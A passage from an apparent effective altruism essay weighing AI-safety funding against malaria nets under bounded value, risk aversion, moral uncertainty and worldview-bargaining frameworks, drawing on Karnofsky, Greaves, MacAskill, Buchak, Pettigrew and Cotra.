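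Nobody knows whether any other planets are inhabited, so being uncertain by 25 billion lives seems modest. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, a funder with that much uncertainty should choose AI over nets, even if we don't assume that we ought to maximize expected value. This requires a distribution that includes both extremely good and extremely bad possibilities. It also requires the funder to care about the total value of the universe rather than about the difference their own money makes.

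### If value has an upper limit

A funder can also avoid fanaticism by holding that the value of an outcome has an upper limit. Pascal could then refuse the mugger because 1,000 quadrillion happy days would not be a thousand times as good as one quadrillion. But a limit can make us too cautious even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two bets on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first bet gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives you 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, the second bet gives you one more second of misery than the first. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery matters more than the extra years of happiness, which implies that you should choose the first bet.

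To see how a limit would change AI's share, we need to know what it costs to reduce the risk. We will guess that $10 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. That is a tenth of the $100 million implied by Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figures, but five times the $2 million it would cost if the risk were 5% and $1 billion removed 1% of that risk.

Now suppose that preventing extinction counts as saving at most 100 times today's population of 8 billion. A one-in-a-million cut then saves 800,000 lives in expectation (10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10¹¹), at $12.50 each. If the limit is 10 times today's population, the price is $125. For comparison, GiveWell's 2019 estimate, which Wilkinson cites, was that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents a child's death for $3,710. The price at today's margin is probably higher, since GiveWell has lowered its funding bar, and that would help AI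 in the comparison. The table uses the 2019 price and gives AI's best share on Karnofsky's curve if nets are the only alternative:

| Most lives that preventing extinction can save | Cost per life at $10 million per one-in-a-million cut | AI's share | Cost per life at $100 million | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (today's population) | $1,250 | 83% | $12,500 | 15% |
| 80 billion (10 times) | $125 | 99% | $1,250 | 83% |
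| 800 billion (100 times) | $12.50 | 99.97% | $125 | 99% |

AI's lead falls to fivefold if the limit is about 14 billion lives at the lower price, or about 135 billion at the higher one. A limit of 14 billion is less than twice the current world population. A funder who accepts it thinks that preventing extinction does little more good than saving everyone alive today, which few people would believe unless they already gave little weight to future generations.

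It also matters which lives count toward the limit. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If the limit is 10 times today's population and counts everyone who ever lives, humanity has already passed it, and saving more lives is worth nothing, whether through nets or AI safety. A smoother limit would make additional lives worth very little instead of nothing, but their value would still depend on how many people lived in the past. To avoid this, the funder has to apply the limit only to the future or to the difference the funder makes.

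A funder can therefore reject fanaticism without giving AI a much smaller share. With a limit of 800 billion lives, a promise with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being true is worth at most 0.00008 lives, so the mugger gets nothing. AI still gets at least 99% of the money at either price. Tarsney's approach also lets a funder refuse the mugger, and it probably still favours AI over nets. A funder who wants to keep a large share for other causes needs a limit not far above the number of people alive today, or a threshold high enough to exclude either the whole AI programme or nearly all of the long future.

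## Risk aversion and the wish to make a difference

Many donors feel it is reckless to give everything to one uncertain cause, even the one with the highest expected value. Open Philanthropy aimed instead to be risk neutral because, as Karnofsky argued, a donor whose grants fail suffers nothing like an investor's bankruptcy.

Lives also differ from money. An extra $10,000 matters much less to someone who earns $100,000 than to someone who earns $10,000, so it makes sense to turn down an even bet of $10,000. But the thousandth person a charity saves from malaria has as much to lose as the first, so a donor needs some other reason to be risk-averse about the number of lives saved.

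### Risk to the world and risk to one's own record

Suppose a funder can spend $1 billion on either of two causes. Each has an independent 50% chance of working, and a cause that works saves one life for every $5,000.

| | Nobody saved | 100,000 saved | 200,000 saved | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to one cause | 50% | – | 50% | 100,000 |
| Half to each | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100,000 |

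Splitting the money halves the chance of saving no one and leaves the expected number of lives saved unchanged. If the funder values results by the square root of the number of lives its own money saves, backing one cause is as good as saving 50,000 people for certain, and splitting is as good as saving about 73,000. If the funder instead applies the square root to the number of people alive in the world, splitting is worth only about 0.16 of a life more than backing one cause, because 200,000 is so small next to eight billion that the square root rises almost in a straight line over that range.

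In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) use "difference-making risk aversion" to mean aversion to risk in how much good one's own actions do. They think it explains why many people split their donations, or choose global health over preventing extinction, even when they accept that this lowers the expected good. Aversion to risk in the world's total value doesn't similarly support either choice, and may favour preventing extinction.

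### Buchak's formula

The square root makes additional lives count for less. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory that leaves their value alone and changes the weight of each outcome instead. For three outcomes worth u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

We start with the value of the worst outcome and add the gain from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p^1.5, the gains count for less, so the worst outcomes matter more.

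With this second R, giving everything to one cause is worth 0.5^1.5 × 200,000 ≈ 70,700 lives. Splitting is worth 0.75^1.5 × 100,000 + 0.25^1.5 × 100,000 ≈ 77,500. The funder would therefore split the money even if splitting it saved 8% fewer lives in expectation. Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide donations instead of giving everything to the most promising organisation.

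This calculation treats the value of the rest of the world as known. If that value is uncertain by billions of lives, and the funder cares about the total, it again makes almost no difference whether the funder splits the money.

### Caution about the world's future

Preventing extinction is a kind of insurance for someone who is risk-averse about the world as a whole. Suppose extinction is the worst outcome, its probability r is small, and survival is worth W. If the risk-averse funder weights a probability p of survival by R(p) = p^1.5, the future is worth (1 − r)^1.5 × W. Lowering r by a small amount δ then adds about 1.5 × δ × W, compared with δ × W for a risk-neutral funder. Malaria nets save the same number of people whatever happens later, so their value doesn't change. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, AI's lead over nets therefore grows from 4,000-fold to 6,000-fold.

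The lead shrinks if a long future is unlikely even if we survive. If survival leads to a long future with probability q, and the expected number of future lives stays the same, the lead is 6,000 × √q. That is 600-fold if q is 1%, and 60-fold if q is 1 in 10,000. It falls to fivefold only if q is below about one in a million.

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) writes that Buchak reached a similar view in a 2019 lecture. She argued that, with a fixed sum to spend, we should put averting extinction ahead of the health of people alive now, and their health ahead of improving the odds of a wonderful long-term future.

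Richard Pettigrew's own conclusion is much more alarming. A future that avoids extinction might be miserable, and he argues that someone who is moderately averse to risk and cares about total happiness should prefer to *hasten* extinction. In a later version, Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives numbers for four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, and the last column shows the weight each future gets when R(p) = p^1.5:

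| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion to how likely they already are. Its expected value is about a billion happy years. But under risk weighting, the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, though it is a hundred times less likely. The donation therefore lowers the risk-weighted value of the future by about 9 million years. A donation that made extinction more likely by the same amount would raise that value by about as much.

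This level of caution isn't extreme. With the same R, a keen birdwatcher would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species as much as a certainty of seeing 35. Pettigrew also argues that a donor's own attitude to risk may not settle what the donor should do. If a climber is roped to seven others, three of whom would rather turn back than risk a serious fall, he thinks she should turn back even though the majority want to go on. He concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, so on this view even a risk-neutral foundation might have to act cautiously on their behalf.

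Pettigrew says he doesn't know what we should conclude from this result. He shows that it holds under large changes in the probability of extinction and in how much a donation affects it, but it depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If the happy future stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the ranking reverses once the happy future's probability is above about 1 in 10,000. If the happy future has a 10% probability, the miserable one would have to be nearly a third as likely for hastening extinction to come out ahead. Pettigrew's probabilities imply only about 10¹² future lives in expectation, a hundredth of Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, so many people who accept the maximizing argument would reject his probabilities.

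The ranking also reverses if the donation prevents extinction without making the miserable future any more likely. AI safety work might do this, since it could also prevent a lasting tyranny that relies on AI. Pettigrew answers a similar point by saying that a charity working to end humanity could also spend part of its money on improving whatever future remained. But funders are choosing between AI safety and nets, not between AI safety and that charity, so they only need to know whether safety work makes the future better or worse.

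Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) weakens the argument further by appealing to stochastic dominance. If our uncertainty about the rest of the universe follows a Cauchy distribution, Pettigrew's donation to prevent extinction stochastically dominates the one to hasten it as long as the middle half of the distribution extends at least 5 × 10¹⁷ years of life on either side of its centre. A population of ten billion would live that many years in 50 million years, which is a modest amount of uncertainty on the scale of the universe.

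### When every donor protects their own record

Difference-making risk aversion can make the world worse even when no one is mistaken about the facts. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but also does some harm, say the equivalent of half a life. The risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed.

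If each donor values the square root of the good they do themselves, each values the risky project as much as saving one life for certain, and the safe project as much as saving 1.5. Both choose the safe project, and together they do three lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four lives. Each donor knows this but still prefers the safe project because it guarantees that *they* will have saved someone.

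The problem doesn't require a second donor. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 or 0 if a donor does nothing. The donor can pay for either of two projects:

| | Heads | Tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – |
| Project A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Project B | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

Project A leaves the world with an equal chance of 20 or 10 units of value, and project B with an equal chance of 21 or 10. B is better for the world. But A guarantees that the donor makes a difference of 10 units, while B might make none, so a donor who is averse enough to making no difference will choose A.

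Greaves and colleagues find a similar problem with *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for gambles whose probabilities are known. A donor might prefer nets because we know roughly from trials how often they save lives, while the effect of AI spending is mostly a guess. But the chance that humanity goes extinct is already extremely ambiguous, and we have no particular reason to think that working to reduce it makes it more ambiguous. Choosing nets avoids ambiguity only about what the donor achieved.

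If several donors care about the difference they make *together*, Rio and Renzo's problem disappears, but then it is hard to say why the group shouldn't include everyone. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who care about the difference they themselves make may want more meaningful lives, which isn't the same as wanting a better world. They leave open whether that can be a good reason for a choice. It is an awkward reason for a foundation whose stated mission is to help others as much as possible.

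### How the rankings change

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023), Laura Duffy compares causes under several formal models of risk aversion. The post is part of a series on alternatives to maximizing expected value.

The results depend on which risk a donor wants to avoid. A donor who wants to avoid making no difference tends to move global health above existential risk, and to favour humans over animals that may not be sentient. Campaigns for chickens do well across the models. Rethink Priorities, citing Duffy, reports that they are never the worst option if we count only the next few generations. That restriction excludes most of what the maximizing argument relies on, so the finding is weak evidence about AI's lead when the far future counts. Rethink Priorities decided to keep calculating expected values but also to use Buchak's theory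 and others, partly to find options that do well on all of them.

Donors need more than a ranking of causes to divide a budget. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* presents two tools for this. In one, users enter how quickly returns diminish in each cause and which decision theory they accept. When they choose to maximize expected value, the tool tends to favour existential risk, though many settings change that. When they apply Buchak's theory to the difference they make, the tool gives most of the money to global health and animal welfare, because the theory penalizes projects that are likely to achieve nothing or to backfire.

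In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its model includes attitudes to risk alongside moral weights and time discounting. Such models can show a donor what a given attitude to risk implies, but they can't show that the donor should have it.

### The size of the share and its price

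A donor who only wants to be confident of achieving something can spend very little on that goal. A foundation with $20 billion could give 1% to nets, almost certainly save about 50,000 lives, and spend the other 99% on AI. To justify giving a large share to nets, the foundation has to care much less about each additional life its own money saves than about the first ones.

The square root is one way to do this. Suppose returns are constant, 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI, and nets save a life for $4,000. The foundation should then give nets a fixed sum and everything else to AI:

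| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Sum for nets | Share of $20 billion | Lives nets save | Expected future lives given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6.25 billion | 31% | 1.6 million | 6.25 billion |
| 0.5% | $250 million | 1.3% | 62,500 | 1.25 billion |
| 1% | $62.5 million | 0.3% | 15,600 | 625 million |
| 5% | $2.5 million | 0.01% | 625 | 125 million |

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figure, this attitude caps AI at 69% of the budget. The cap gives up 31% of the expected good and leaves humanity's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe about 1 in 16,000 lower than it could be. If the chance is 5%, the figure AI researchers gave in the survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, the cap almost disappears. The amount spent on nets also stays fixed as the foundation gets richer, so nets' share of the budget falls.

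Buchak's theory doesn't produce a cap here. When R is p raised to a power above 1, each additional dollar for AI adds more risk-weighted value than the one before, while the return on nets stays constant, so the best choice is to give everything to one or the other. At the 0.1% risk, a foundation with $20 billion gives everything to AI if the power is 1.5, and everything to nets if it is 2.

The verdict also depends on how many people share the decision. If 200 million donors gave $100 each, the total would still be $20 billion. But with a power of 1.5, each donor would see only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe and would choose nets. Their money would save 5 million lives, while the foundation could expect to save 20 billion lives by spending the same amount on AI.

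## Comparing value across moral theories

A funder who is neutral about risk may still doubt the ethics behind the maximizing argument. They may suspect that adding happy people to the future isn't good at all, or is much less good than helping people who already exist. Even so, on the leading account of how to act under moral uncertainty, a 10% credence in longtermist ethics can be enough to justify giving longtermist causes nearly all the money, rather than a proportional 10%.

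### Credence multiplied by stakes

On this account, we calculate an option's *expected choiceworthiness* by multiplying its value according to each moral theory by our credence in that theory and adding up the results. We should then pick the option with the highest total. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule for theories whose values we can compare. We already use expected value when we are unsure about biology or physics, and they think it would be arbitrary to use another rule when we are unsure about ethics.

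Open Philanthropy's January 2018 post contains numbers we can put into the rule. Karnofsky wrote that his intuitions still leaned against giving much weight to people who would not otherwise exist. But he saw a substantial chance, "easily over 10%", that he would eventually change his mind. He might come to believe that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times as much as a simple count of the lives saved today implies. If the simple count is right otherwise, preventing extinction is worth

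0.1 × 10¹² + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 10¹¹

times the simple count. His doubts reduce the trillion only to 100 billion.

The 10% is a forecast of what Karnofsky will believe. It equals his credence in the view only if he expects to change his mind for good reasons. The difference hardly matters, because a credence of 0.1% would still give a factor of a billion.

### When the total view takes over

On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being, so adding happy lives is good in proportion to their number. Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* that if we have any credence in this view, however small, it comes to determine the ranking of options by expected choiceworthiness as the number of people at stake grows.

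Suppose a policy would make everyone now alive slightly better off but slightly raise the risk of extinction. On a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist, the policy is good by a fixed amount. On the total view, it is bad by an amount that grows with the number of people who might live later. With enough future people, the loss outweighs the gain however low our credence in the total view, as long as it is above zero.

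The result depends on several conditions:

- We can compare amounts of value across theories, and the rate at which we convert one theory's units into another's doesn't depend on the size of the population.
- No rival theory opposes the total view by an amount that also grows without limit.
- The future lives are good enough. On *critical-level* views, adding a person is an improvement only if that person's well-being is above a certain level. A 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical-level view work like a 50% credence in a single view with a fifth of that critical level. If most future lives fall below the combined level, a larger future counts as worse.

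Greaves and Ord also set aside theories that only rank outcomes without measuring the differences, and theories that leave some outcomes unranked.

To test whether real populations are large enough, they suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people living in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. It would lose the equivalent of seven million lives and save an expected 700 million future ones. The total view therefore favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it, and a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice.

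The second condition is less secure than it may seem. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views are unbounded too. On the strongest of these, miserable lives make the future worse but happy lives don't make it better. If a funder has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in this asymmetric view, and a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, then a vast future has positive expected value only if fewer than one life in 11 is miserable. Such a funder could still pay for AI safety work that prevents misery, but would have a much weaker reason to prevent extinction.

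Other rivals to the total view may be closer to it than they look. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that under certain circumstances many theories that don't simply add up value lead to the same conclusions as theories that do. One example is the average view, on which only average well-being matters. If we add m people with well-being w to a much larger population of n people whose average is a, the average changes by about m(w − a)/n. This is proportional to m(w − a), the value of adding those people on a critical-level view with the critical level at a. The approximation works only if the population we can't affect is much larger than the one we can. About 100 billion people have lived so far, far fewer than the 10¹⁴ who might follow, so the unaffected population would have to include a large number of animals or of beings elsewhere in the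 universe.

### Which unit to hold fixed

All of this requires a common scale, and Karnofsky doubted that one exists. He illustrated the problem with two ways of weighing chickens against humans. Suppose a funder has 10% credence in an animal-inclusive view, on which improving a chicken's life counts 1% as much as improving a human's, and 90% in a human-centric view, on which it counts a trillionth as much.

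*Method A* assigns a value of 1 to improving a human life on both views. Improving a chicken's life is then worth 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.001, so improving one human life is worth as much as improving the lives of about 1,000 chickens.

*Method B* sets the value of improving a chicken's life at 1 on both views. The expected value of improving a human life is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10¹² ≈ 9 × 10¹¹, so improving one human life counts as much as improving the lives of 900 billion chickens.

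In Open Philanthropy's hypothetical comparison of cage-free campaigns with health grants, the money that improves one human year could instead improve 500,000 chicken-years. The campaigns are therefore 500 times better than the health grants under method A and nearly two million times worse under method B. The two methods differ only in their choice of unit, since the funder's credences and the exchange rate within each view are the same in both.

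Karnofsky thought that a similar analysis applied to the long-term future, although he didn't carry it out. The factor of 100 billion came from holding the value of saving present lives fixed, as in method A. If we instead fix the value of preventing extinction at 1 on both views, saving as many lives as there are people today is worth 1 on the near-termist view and 10⁻¹² on the long-termist one. The expected value of saving those lives is 0.9, so preventing extinction is worth only about 1.1 times as much. On the conservative figures used earlier, saving a present life costs about three times as much through AI as through nets. AI is therefore nearly three times worse than nets on this method, rather than tens of billions of times better.

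The same reversal can happen between the total and average views. MacAskill and colleagues note that if we treat the two as agreeing about a world with one inhabitant, the total view determines the answer to almost every real question about population, whereas the average view does if they agree about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

But some choices of unit are more natural than others. The total view and a present-only view agree about how good it is to extend an existing person's life, but disagree about who else counts. This is a good reason to hold the value of a present life fixed. Greaves and Ord find this the natural comparison, as do MacAskill and colleagues. Under method B, someone who switched from the total view to the present-only view would have to conclude that each living person matters a trillion times as much as they had thought. Karnofsky himself found method A more intuitive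 for chickens.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that the total view will then override the present-only view in most decisions that affect the long-term future. They compare this to the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion, before the first atomic test, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists did the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would conclude from this that destroying the planet is less bad than it seems.

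But they also argue that two theories can rank every option identically and still differ in how much is at stake. In their example, Sophie used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She may have concluded that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. More is at stake in every choice under the second conclusion than under the first.

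If this is possible, a funder needs credences in different versions of each theory. Suppose the funder has 10% credence in the trillion-fold view, 89% in ordinary near-termism, and 1% in a version of near-termism that gives every present life a trillion times the value it has on the other views. Preventing extinction is then worth only 11 times the simple count, rather than 100 billion times.

Greaves and Ord recommend having very low credence in such inflated theories, which they call "hysterical". That seems right, but lowering the 1% to one in 10 million would reduce the factor from 100 billion to a million, and nearly all the money would still go to AI. The factor depends on credences so small that no one could defend a particular value for them.

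### Other ways to choose

A funder who rejects expected choiceworthiness could act on the most likely theory, rescale the theories to give them equal influence, or treat them as incomparable. Suppose the funder has 60% credence in the present-only view and 40% in the total view, and can make one of three grants. The first two rows of the table give invented values for the grants, in units of one present life:

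| | Nets | Biosecurity | AI safety | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-only view (60%) | 10 | 8 | 2 | Nets |
| Total view (40%) | 10 | 6,000 | 10,000 | AI safety |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 10 | 2,405 | 4,001 | AI safety |
| Most likely theory | 10 | 8 | 2 | Nets |
| Variance normalization | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.37 | Biosecurity |
| Theories incomparable | – | – | – | None |

A funder who acts on the most likely theory doesn't split the money. Nets get everything when the theory that favors them has 60% credence, and AI risk would get everything if credence in the total view rose to 51%. The rule also ignores how much is at stake under each theory. In the table, the funder gives up a 40% chance of doing 1,000 times as much good.

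More seriously, the winner depends on how we count theories. Karnofsky distinguished an animal-inclusive version of long-termism from a human-centric one, then treated them as almost the same because they recommend similar grants. Suppose a funder has 25% credence in animal-inclusive long-termism, 20% in human-centric long-termism, 30% in human-centric near-termism, and 25% in animal-inclusive near-termism. Long-termism wins with 45% if we count it as one theory, but human-centric near-termism wins with 30% if we count long-termism as two.

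The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose counting two theories as one only if we are certain that we will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this divides theories too finely. Someone might have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that give priority to the worst off. Under the proposal, this person should follow utilitarianism because they have the most credence in it, even when it conflicts with all the other 98.

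*Variance normalization* rescales moral theories so that they all have the same spread of values. We subtract each theory's average value across the options, divide by its standard deviation, and then weight the results by credence. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this method for theories that have no common scale, because it gives theories with equal credence equal influence. In the table, it favours biosecurity, which does fairly well on both views. It also offers the best support for dividing a budget, because once the stakes are equal, moderately diminishing returns can justify a large split.

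But the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. If nets and AI are the only options, nets score 0.2 and AI scores −0.2. Adding a harmful project worth −50 on both views stretches the present-only scale far more than the total one. This shrinks the gap between nets and AI on the present-only view, so AI wins, 0.90 to 0.23. We could avoid this by normalizing over every conceivable option, but no one knows how to do that in practice. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options and accept the reversals.

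They also reject variance normalization for theories that do share a scale. Suppose someone who counted only human welfare decides that animals matter too. Rescaling the new theory to have the same spread as the old one could imply that humans now matter less, even though only the person's view of animals has changed. The total view similarly adds future people to those the present-only view counts. So a funder who wants to use variance normalization to limit the total view's influence must first explain why the value of a present life isn't a common unit between the two views.

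A funder could instead hold that no fact settles how the theories compare. One grant is then better than another only if it is better under every way of scaling the theories against each other. In the table, the two views rank the three grants in opposite orders, so none of the grants is better than any other. This permits splitting the money, but also giving all or none of it to AI. Coefficient Giving's preferred argument for worldview diversification therefore needs a further principle, such as a fair bargain between worldviews, to justify particular shares.

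Even a small credence in incomparability can also leave a person's options unranked. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which one person's welfare can't be compared with another's. This person can save 100 lives or spare someone else a headache. If we allow every possible way of scaling the two theories, neither choice is better, because some scalings make the headache matter more. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this conclusion by normalizing the theories' variances, so a funder who uses their method will again have a definite ranking in most cases.

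### Distrusting the calculation itself

Some people reject longtermism for reasons other than population ethics. Karnofsky found it reasonable to be suspicious of radical conclusions drawn from speculation about the far future, partly because such speculation seems to have a very poor record, or is widely believed to. A funder who maximizes expected value would assign this suspicion a probability. But even 99% confidence that we shouldn't act on trillion-fold figures leaves a factor of 10 billion, so the suspicion would make almost no difference to the funder's decision.

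Open Philanthropy's post calls this procedure "question-begging". Near-termists object that speculative numbers shouldn't settle how we give, and the procedure uses a speculative number to decide whether that objection matters. But ignoring the calculation would also beg the question, because it assumes the objection is correct. Karnofsky admitted that it wasn't clear what method could be fair to both possibilities.

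A critic can reply with Sempere's point that grants imply an exchange rate even if the funder never names one. On Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figures, choosing bed nets over AI makes sense only if preventing extinction is worth less than 25 billion present lives, or about three times the world's population. If the moral theories share a unit of value, a funder who accepts that rate can give Karnofsky's trillion-fold view a credence of at most about two in a trillion, while Karnofsky gave it more than 10%.

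This reply shows that a funder can't avoid comparing causes by keeping money in separate buckets, but it doesn't show that the right rate is 10% times a trillion. A funder can choose a rate by judgment, keep to it from year to year, and give no weight to figures it considers meaningless.

But a rate chosen by judgment may still favour AI. Karnofsky suggested that a near-termist might count future generations up to a limit of about 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today, or 80 billion to 800 billion lives. At the prices used earlier to test such limits, AI would get between 83% and 99.97% of the money. Alternatively, he suggested counting only the good that people could in principle observe within about 50 years. Nets would then do better than AI if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and worse if it is 5%, as in the earlier comparison that counted only people alive today.

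## A capped share as a bargain, a hedge or a practical rule

A funder who can't settle on an exchange rate between worldviews still has to decide how much money to give each one. It could choose a split that advocates of the different worldviews would agree to, or compromise between maximizing expected value and dividing the money in proportion to its credence in each worldview. It could also split the money because working in several fields has practical advantages. All three approaches support giving some money to causes other than AI, but the amounts differ a lot.

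### An agreement made before anyone is rich

In 2016 Karnofsky suggested imagining the worldviews as people with different values that argument wouldn't change, who negotiate before they know how much money each will have. This is a version of the *veil of ignorance*, which the philosopher John Rawls used to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Karnofsky thought they might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others should put some of it into everyone's favourite causes, up to some point of diminishing returns.

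His estimate that ten times the money does only twice as much good makes this agreement attractive. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of getting a whole fortune, and a tenth of the fortune would do X of good in any of their causes. Without an agreement, each person has a 10% chance of 2X of good in their own cause, an expected value of 0.2X. If the winner has to split the money equally, every cause gets X of good for certain. The winner ends up worse off, but "only by 50%", while the expected good for each person's cause is five times higher before anyone knows who will win.

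The gain comes entirely from diminishing returns. If returns were constant, a 10% chance of doing 10X of good would be worth the same as doing X for certain, so nobody would have a reason to agree to the bargain.

Karnofsky's wording also requires less than an equal split. The rich person has to fund the other causes only up to the point where returns fall steeply. If that point is $30 million a year, in line with his 2016 estimate, and there are nine other causes, a funder who spends $1 billion a year owes them $270 million and can give the remaining 73% to AI. (Cash transfers, with their nearly constant returns, are an exception.)

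### Deals about what the world turns out to be like

Open Philanthropy's 2018 post also describes a *fairness agreement*, a deal people would have made before they knew which problems were large, neglected or easy to solve. A funder can carry out such a deal afterwards, even though nobody ever made it. Under such an agreement, long-termist buckets would get more money if catastrophic risks turned out to be greater than anyone would have guessed before looking into them.

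Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who worked on how to divide its money, gave an example in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Three worldviews each get a third of the money before anyone knows the relevant facts. The biggest existential risk then turns out to be an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of killing us. Letting the longtermists keep their third would seem unfair, because they would gladly have agreed beforehand to give it up in a world this safe in return for more money in a dangerous one.

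We can work out how much they would get in the dangerous one. Suppose a longtermist and a near-termist each start with a claim to half the money, whatever the world turns out to be like. Both think there is a probability q that humanity is in serious danger, and the longtermist has no use for money otherwise. Returns are logarithmic. The two then trade claims on money in the dangerous world for claims on money in the safe one. The longtermist spends everything on the dangerous world, while the near-termist, who can do as much good in either, spends only a fraction q on it. Their claims are worth the same to begin with, so the longtermist ends up with 1/(1 + q) of the money if the danger is real:

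| Chance of danger, as judged beforehand | Longtermist's share if the danger is real | Longtermist's share if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 0% |

So a fair bargain doesn't necessarily limit AI to a modest share. If a danger as serious as AI would have seemed very unlikely beforehand, the bargain supports giving nearly everything to the long-termist buckets. Karnofsky expected these buckets to do well under fairness agreements because he thought advanced AI might make now an unusually good time to influence the long-term future.

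It is hard to decide what "beforehand" means. Cotra asked whether factory farms cause more suffering than we should have expected at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and found it very hard to say. The problem is even worse for the size of the universe. A longtermist who bargained before knowing the number of stars would have given up almost all influence in small universes to get more in enormous ones. Our universe has a vast number of stars but could have had far more, so the longtermist might now owe nearly all their influence to the other parties to the bargain.

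Cotra thought this was a reason to take some money from the longtermists, but not all of it. She preferred to ask what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected when they started out around 2010. If they were surprised at how cheaply they could help chickens, for example, chickens should get more. Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that there was no obvious reason to give special weight to what those people happened to believe. She suggested putting perhaps a quarter of the money under fairness agreements, mostly of this less theoretical kind.

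The result also depends on whose money the agreement covers. Open Philanthropy wrote that if two worldviews seemed equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of them, a funder might have to give more to the other. If that funder controlled the remaining 1%, an equal division of the world's philanthropy would require it to give everything to the neglected worldview. In 2018 this reasoning favoured work on reducing catastrophic risks. It will favour that work less if the Anthropic money arrives and much of it goes to AI safety.

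### Outlier opportunities and seats at the table

Open Philanthropy's outlier opportunities principle supports much smaller sums. Under this principle, a funder gives up an ordinary amount of good on one worldview to do an exceptional amount on another. In the rare disease example, the treatment costs $1 million out of a $100 million budget, so funding it requires a 1% share for the human-centric worldview, and only for as long as there is something that good to fund.

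The post considers a broader reading, in which the first money behind any worldview is often an outlier because it pays for hiring staff, finding the best grants and advising other donors. It calls this highly debatable in any particular case. Even if this reading is right, it justifies a starting budget for each worldview, and a larger one only where funders keep finding exceptional grants.

Cotra saw the principle as an easy kind of fairness agreement, in which a worldview gets a bonus when its opportunities are surprisingly good by its own standard. Wiblin pointed out that this could reward worldviews with very low standards, since someone who thinks helping a single person is fantastically good will find outstanding opportunities everywhere. Cotra replied that a funder first has to decide which worldviews to admit. For instance, Open Philanthropy doesn't admit the view that charity starts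 at home, but she could imagine admitting one focused on economic growth.

Deciding which worldviews to include can matter as much as the bargain itself. An equal split gives long-termist causes half the money if the animal-inclusive and human-centric versions of long-termism count as separate worldviews alongside the two near-termist ones, but only a third if they count as one. Karnofsky called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled", though he found it a useful starting point.

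### Bargaining according to credence

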